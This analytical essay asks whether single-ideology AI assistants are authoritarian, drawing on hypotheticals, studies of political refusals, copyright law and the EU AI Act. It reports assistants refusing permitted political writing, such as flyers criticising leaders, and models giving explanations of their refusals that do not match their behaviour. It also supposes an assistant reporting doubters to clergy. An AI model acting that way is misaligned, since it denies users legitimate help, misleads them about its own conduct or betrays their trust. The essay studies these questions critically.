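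One way to judge whether a church's assistant is authoritarian is to look at how it handles a doubter's questions, such as why some believers reject a teaching or how a person leaves the church. If it answers honestly, it is teaching from a point of view. But if it passes the doubter's name to the clergy for discipline, the church is using it to control people, even if all its answers about doctrine are accurate.

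A model tuned only to support free elections, a free press and equal rights is also built for a single ideology. If the argument that single-ideology models are inherently authoritarian were sound, this model would be authoritarian for favouring democracy, which is a good reason to doubt the argument.

The model could still treat dissent badly. A student might ask for the best case for monarchy or for letting experts overrule voters. If the model refuses because such views are undemocratic, it acts in an authoritarian way, even though it is defending democracy. Refusing to help a government track protesters is different, because that refusal doesn't stop anyone from hearing an opinion and it protects people who want to express one.

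Even those refusals raise a question about who holds power. In Hall's account of the debate, one side argues that powerful models need good values, or bad actors will use them as tools. The other argues that an elected government may have a legitimate reason for a request that sounds sinister, and that a private company shouldn't overrule it. This objection is strongest for ambiguous requests, such as one to improve a system for scoring citizens' engagement, and weakest for a request to rig an election.

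Users are also less likely to notice the ideology in this model than in the church's, because many people in a democracy will see this model's values as common sense. It therefore probably needs a label more than the party's assistant does.

Among the examples with good evidence, China comes closest to having a state model. Several companies compete there, but all their public models must follow the same political rules. Those restrictions seem to go beyond promoting the official ideology. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused pro-government requests more than twice as often when the user wanted to organise people as when the user only wanted to express an opinion. Refusing the party's supporters would make little sense if the restrictions were meant only to promote its doctrine.

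Suppose a state bans every assistant except one and makes that one perfectly balanced, so that it describes the opposition's wage policy as fairly as the government's. This would be much better than a propaganda machine, but the state would still have taken away people's ability to compare the assistant's answers with another model's. The state could also change those answers overnight, and people would have to rely on its goodwill.

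### The best replies on each side

Someone who thinks such a model is inherently authoritarian could drop the claim about shutting out dissent and focus on persuasion. You can change a human socialist's mind about wages, at least in principle, but no argument will change an answer that a developer has hard-coded into a model. There is something authoritarian about a model that can try to persuade millions of people at once when none of them can change its answer.

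The defect is real, but books and recorded speeches have it too, and general-purpose models don't usually learn from a conversation once it ends either. The imbalance becomes dangerous when people can't get away from the speaker, which again depends on control.

The defender could also argue that an owner who believes in one doctrine and has a persuasive model to spread it may be tempted to remove the competition. That is a good reason to watch such owners closely, especially those who hold political office. But the temptation doesn't make the model authoritarian, any more than a party newspaper is authoritarian because a dictator could make it compulsory reading.

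The best counterargument is that a model people consider neutral can serve authoritarian control just as well. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, provides some evidence in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it.

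According to AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude wrote pamphlets criticising Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and China's leader. The requests came from Australia, where those countries' speech restrictions don't apply. When the models gave opinions, they were also more likely to advise against protesting under restrictive governments, often because of the danger to the protester.

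The Board used a small number of prompts and couldn't identify the cause of the refusals. Some may be sincerely meant to keep users out of prison, but either way a Thai dissident can't get a flyer written.

Today that dissident can try another model or write the flyer by hand. If a government allowed only one assistant, it could choose a respected general-purpose model with no declared ideology and still suppress much of the dissent it wanted to silence. A country that banned all partisan models to protect voters from bias, and licensed a single neutral assistant instead, would create the conditions for authoritarian control.

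### What four safeguards change

Disclosure, choice, fair statement of opposing views and openness to correction all make a model less likely to be authoritarian, but they address different problems.

Disclosure removes hidden loyalties. The Oversight Board recommends telling users when a law, company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and naming the country and the restriction. Users can't rely on the model's own explanation, because some models in the Board's test cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised the leaders of freer countries without mentioning that policy.

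Fair statement of opposing views is the remedy for authoritarian conduct, and the opponents themselves are the best judges of it.

Choice weakens control, but only if the alternatives differ. Ten assistants that follow the same government's rules give people very little political choice, even if their styles vary widely. People also need to be able to afford the alternatives and use them without being punished.

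Correction means that someone outside the organisation, such as a court, regulator or newspaper, can expose an error and get it fixed, which makes the owner answerable. A church or party could offer a weaker version by publishing the complaints it receives and its replies.

The labour ministry's assistant, which is the only one on school and library computers and withholds the unemployment figures, illustrates how much each safeguard achieves. Suppose reformers add them one at a time:

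1. **Disclosure.** A notice says that the assistant withholds the figures. People now know that something is missing, but they still can't see it.
2. **Fair statement.** The assistant describes the opposition's wage policy accurately. People can understand the argument but can't check it against the figures.
3. **Correction.** A court can order the ministry to release the figures. The ministry now has to answer to someone, so its control is much weaker.
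4. **Choice.** Schools and libraries offer other assistants. The ministry's version is now one more government information service, and anyone who distrusts it can go elsewhere.

Only the fair statement of opposing views depends on the model's character. The ministry could provide the other three without retraining the model.

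## Do a model's minor harmless uses change the judgement of its main use?

Minor harmless uses hardly affect what a model is for. They can affect whether it does more good than harm, but only if people couldn't easily get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a political party builds an assistant to win support for its programme, and the assistant also suggests recipes and translates letters. The recipes and translations benefit the people who use them, but the assistant's main purpose is still to win support for the party's programme.

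### Purpose, balance and blame

People who defend a partisan model by pointing to its recipes often run three questions together:

- What is the model for?
- Does it do more good than harm?
- Who is to blame for the harm?

We can find out what the model is for by asking which part its makers would keep if they had to give up the rest. If the party would drop the recipes to save the political answers, the assistant is for politics. The recipes matter here only as evidence of the party's aim. If the party had spent nine-tenths of its budget on cooking features, we would have some reason to doubt that the aim was political.

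Recipes and translations count directly towards the balance of good and harm. For a migrant who can't read a letter from the hospital, an accurate translation may do far more good than a one-sided paragraph about the minimum wage does harm.

Blame depends on who intended the harm, who knew about it and who could have prevented it. Suppose the party rented a general-purpose model from a company and secretly instructed it to misstate opponents' views. The company could fairly defend itself by pointing to the model's many harmless uses, but the party couldn't, because it added the instruction.

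How a model treats dissent is separate from its minor harmless uses. If the assistant tells a user that no honest person opposes a higher minimum wage, giving a good recipe in another conversation doesn't correct that falsehood.

### Three ways to identify the main use

The three obvious ways to identify a model's main use can give different results for the party's assistant:

| Method | What to look at | Main use of the party's assistant | Weakness |
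|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' purpose | Instructions, training data, advertising | Winning support | Makers can hide their purpose or have several |
| Share of use | What people ask for | Recipes and translations | Trivial and important requests count equally |
| Effects | What changes because the model exists | Depends on whether it persuades anyone | Effects are hard to measure |

Politics accounts for a small share of most assistants' use. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found politics in 3.9% of them, under a definition broad enough to include help with a government form. In the largest collection, elections and voting came up in about one in 600 conversations.

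These collections aren't random samples of users. Of the conversations people shared through public links, 18.7% were political, probably because people tend to share what they think will interest others.

Politics was slightly more common in authoritarian countries, at 4.0% of conversations compared with 3.1% in democracies. Zu suggests that people there may turn to AI when other political information is censored or hard to trust, but also notes that those who can get access may be unusually interested in politics. Political conversations are a small share of use in these countries, but honest answers may be hardest to find there, so for someone without a free newspaper these conversations could matter more than all the others.

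The measured share of each use also depends on how researchers sort the requests. In their 2025 study of ChatGPT, as Zu summarises it, Chatterji and colleagues classed nearly four-fifths of conversations as practical guidance, seeking information or writing. These categories can obscure political use, because a question about a party's tax plans could count as seeking information, and a letter to a member of parliament as writing.

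*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used a program to find the topics in the data. In Nigeria, current affairs was the second-largest topic with only 7.0% of conversations, because people use a general assistant for so many things.

How often people use something is a poor guide to what it is for. A smoke alarm is silent nearly all the time, but its purpose is to detect smoke.

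Looking at effects avoids this problem, but a model's largest effect may not be the one its builder intended. If the party's assistant persuaded as few people as the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment did, its recipes might well be its largest effect, even though the party built it to persuade.

The makers' purpose is therefore the best guide to what a model is for, and the other two methods are useful evidence when the makers are secretive. An ideological name doesn't prove that a model's main purpose is ideological. The makers of the Xi Jinping Thought chatbot, for example, may have meant it mainly for office work.

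### Tests from copyright law

American courts have long dealt with products that have both good and bad uses. In 1911 the Supreme Court heard a case against a company that had made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben-Hur* and sold copies to distributors. The company argued that it had only sold the film, not shown it. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), a lower court had already rejected the defence that buyers could watch the film innocently in private. The Supreme Court held the company liable because it had advertised its films for public showings, the use "for which especially they were made".

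In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

Ochoa points out that the majority worded its test differently in three consecutive sentences, asking whether people widely used the product for legitimate purposes, whether it was merely capable of substantial lawful uses, and whether those uses were commercially significant. If the party's assistant could write excellent recipes but nobody wanted them, it would pass the capability test but fail the wide-use test. The digital rights group EFF takes the generous reading, under which the public keeps a technology's lawful uses even if most customers break the law with it.

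*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that people used mainly to copy music and films illegally. A lower court had cleared the two companies that distributed it because the software also had lawful uses. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". Merely knowing that some customers will infringe isn't enough to make it liable.

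The Court reasoned similarly in March 2026, when it cleared the internet provider Cox of liability for its customers' file-sharing. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* explains that a provider is now liable only if it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful uses.

Almost any language model would pass the Sony test, since nearly all of them can translate a letter. The Grokster test is more useful because it depends on what the maker promoted. If the party advertised its assistant as a way to convert undecided voters, the recipes would be no defence. The call by Gab's chief executive for Christians to join an "AI arms race" is this kind of evidence about Arya.

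But the comparison with copyright fails in two ways. Copying a film without permission is often illegal, while arguing for a higher minimum wage is not, so there may be no wrongdoing to hold anyone responsible for. Sony also let its customers choose what to record, whereas the party has already decided what its assistant will argue. The assistant is more like the *Ben-Hur* film than the video recorder in that respect.

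Sony also couldn't alter a recorder after selling it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct the political answers and leave the recipes alone, so it can't claim that correcting the answers would deprive the public of the recipes. That defence works better for a model people have already downloaded.

These cases are mainly about blame. A court can decide that a company isn't liable for its customers' behaviour without deciding whether its product does more good than harm.

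### "Intended purpose" in European law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems, such as those meant to influence elections. Whether these duties apply to a model depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a chatbot as high-risk if a party uses it to persuade voters to support a candidate or policy, even if it persuades nobody. A chatbot that gives neutral information on behalf of an election authority would not be high-risk.

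Adding recipes to the party's chatbot wouldn't change its classification. The European Commission does exclude separable functions that providers release independently of a high-risk system and that don't contribute to its high-risk purpose. A separate recipe app from the same party would presumably be excluded, unless the party used it to send people to the chatbot. The draft describes political persuasion as legitimate and treats the extra duties for high-risk systems as safeguards, so the high-risk label isn't a condemnation.

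General-purpose systems fit this scheme less well. The draft treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses. But a general-purpose chatbot stays out of the election category if it has adequate safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice.

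The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user defines the intended purpose of a tool such as ChatGPT, because the user decides what to do with it. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention, but it fairly describes how people use such tools. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* notes that the concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law and is an awkward fit for systems that have no specific purpose. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the duties for this category don't apply until December 2027.

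### The People's Receiver

A harmless use can also help a harmful one reach more people. In 1933 the Nazi government launched the *Volksempfänger*, or People's Receiver, a cheap radio. Its model number, 301, referred to 30 January, the day Hitler became chancellor.

The government controlled German broadcasting, but music took up more than half of the airtime. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, told broadcasters that they must above all avoid being boring. A family might buy the set for dance music and then hear Hitler on the same station.

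People used the People's Receiver mostly to listen to music, but its makers intended it to bring the government's voice into people's homes. The music did both good and harm, because it gave listeners pleasure and also drew an audience for the propaganda.

The radio didn't create the government's monopoly. It could pick up some foreign stations, especially at night, and the government made listening to them a crime in 1939. In a country with independent broadcasters, the same radio would have received their programmes.

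Chatbot users choose the subject, so someone who asks for a soup recipe normally gets only the recipe, whereas a radio listener waiting for a dance band may have to sit through a speech. Grok was an exception in May 2025, when it raised South African politics in reply to unrelated questions, and users noticed quickly. A more realistic danger is that people who have had hundreds of good recipes from an assistant come to trust it and then ask it about wages as well.

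### A worked example: 95 harmless requests and 5 political ones

Suppose that 95 of every 100 requests to the party's assistant are harmless and 5 are political. Each harmless answer does 1 point of good, and each political answer does 10 points of harm by misrepresenting the party's opponents. These numbers are invented.

The value of the harmless answers depends on what users would do without the assistant. If another model would serve them equally well, they gain nothing from using this one:

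| | Another model would serve the 95 equally well | No other model would serve them |
|---|---|---|
| Good from harmless answers | 0 | +95 |
| Harm from political answers | −50 | −50 |
| Balance | −50 | +45 |

The assistant has the same purpose and does the same harm in both columns, but the balance of good and harm differs. Where no other model exists, shutting down the assistant would leave people worse off, because they would lose 95 points of good to avoid 50 points of harm.

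The recipes are a reason to keep the assistant running, but they don't justify political answers that misrepresent the party's opponents. If the party could correct those answers and keep the recipes, the balance would rise from +45 to +95.

The balance also depends on how much harm each political answer does. With 95 points of good and 5 political answers, the good and harm are equal at 19 points of harm per answer. If these users have no other model that can write recipes, they may also have no other model to check its political claims, so the harm per answer could be well above 10 points. At 20 points, the balance would be −5.

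Any comparison with other models must also count the harm. If users would have got the same distorted answers elsewhere, this assistant adds less harm than the table suggests.

The recipes can also increase the harm, as music did on the radio. Suppose people ask 3 of the 5 political questions only because they were already using the assistant to cook. The recipes then add 30 points of harm. If people could get equally good recipes from another model, the assistant's recipes provide no benefit to offset that harm, and the assistant would be less harmful without them.

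### When the harmless uses are the main use

All of this assumes that a model's harmless uses are minor, but someone could reply that they are the main use of a truly general-purpose model. Its makers built it for many tasks, most requests have nothing to do with politics, and most of its benefits come from work such as tutoring. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that tutoring makes up about 10% of ChatGPT messages. Even political requests are mostly practical. In the conversations that Zu studied, 64.7% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and only 9.4% expressed opinions or argued.

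This reply is right about ChatGPT, and probably about DeepSeek's models too. People use DeepSeek's models to write code and solve mathematics problems, so it would be misleading to call them mainly propaganda tools just because Chinese law imposes a political line on them.

But people can judge the political answers separately. DeepSeek's skill at mathematics doesn't help a user whose question about Chinese politics it refuses to answer. A model can be a good general assistant and still behave in an authoritarian way on one subject.

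A very popular model can also receive many political messages even if they are a small share of its use. OpenAI reported about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, according to Zu. If only 1% were political, that would be 180 million a week.

The reply also depends on the model really being general-purpose. A party could put its political instructions into a free homework helper and advertise only the homework help. Outsiders could check whether the instructions single out political subjects, whether the party conceals them, and whether it keeps them when they drive users away. If the party lost money for years rather than remove them, it would have offered homework help to find an audience, and even millions of homework questions would not make homework the reason it built the model.
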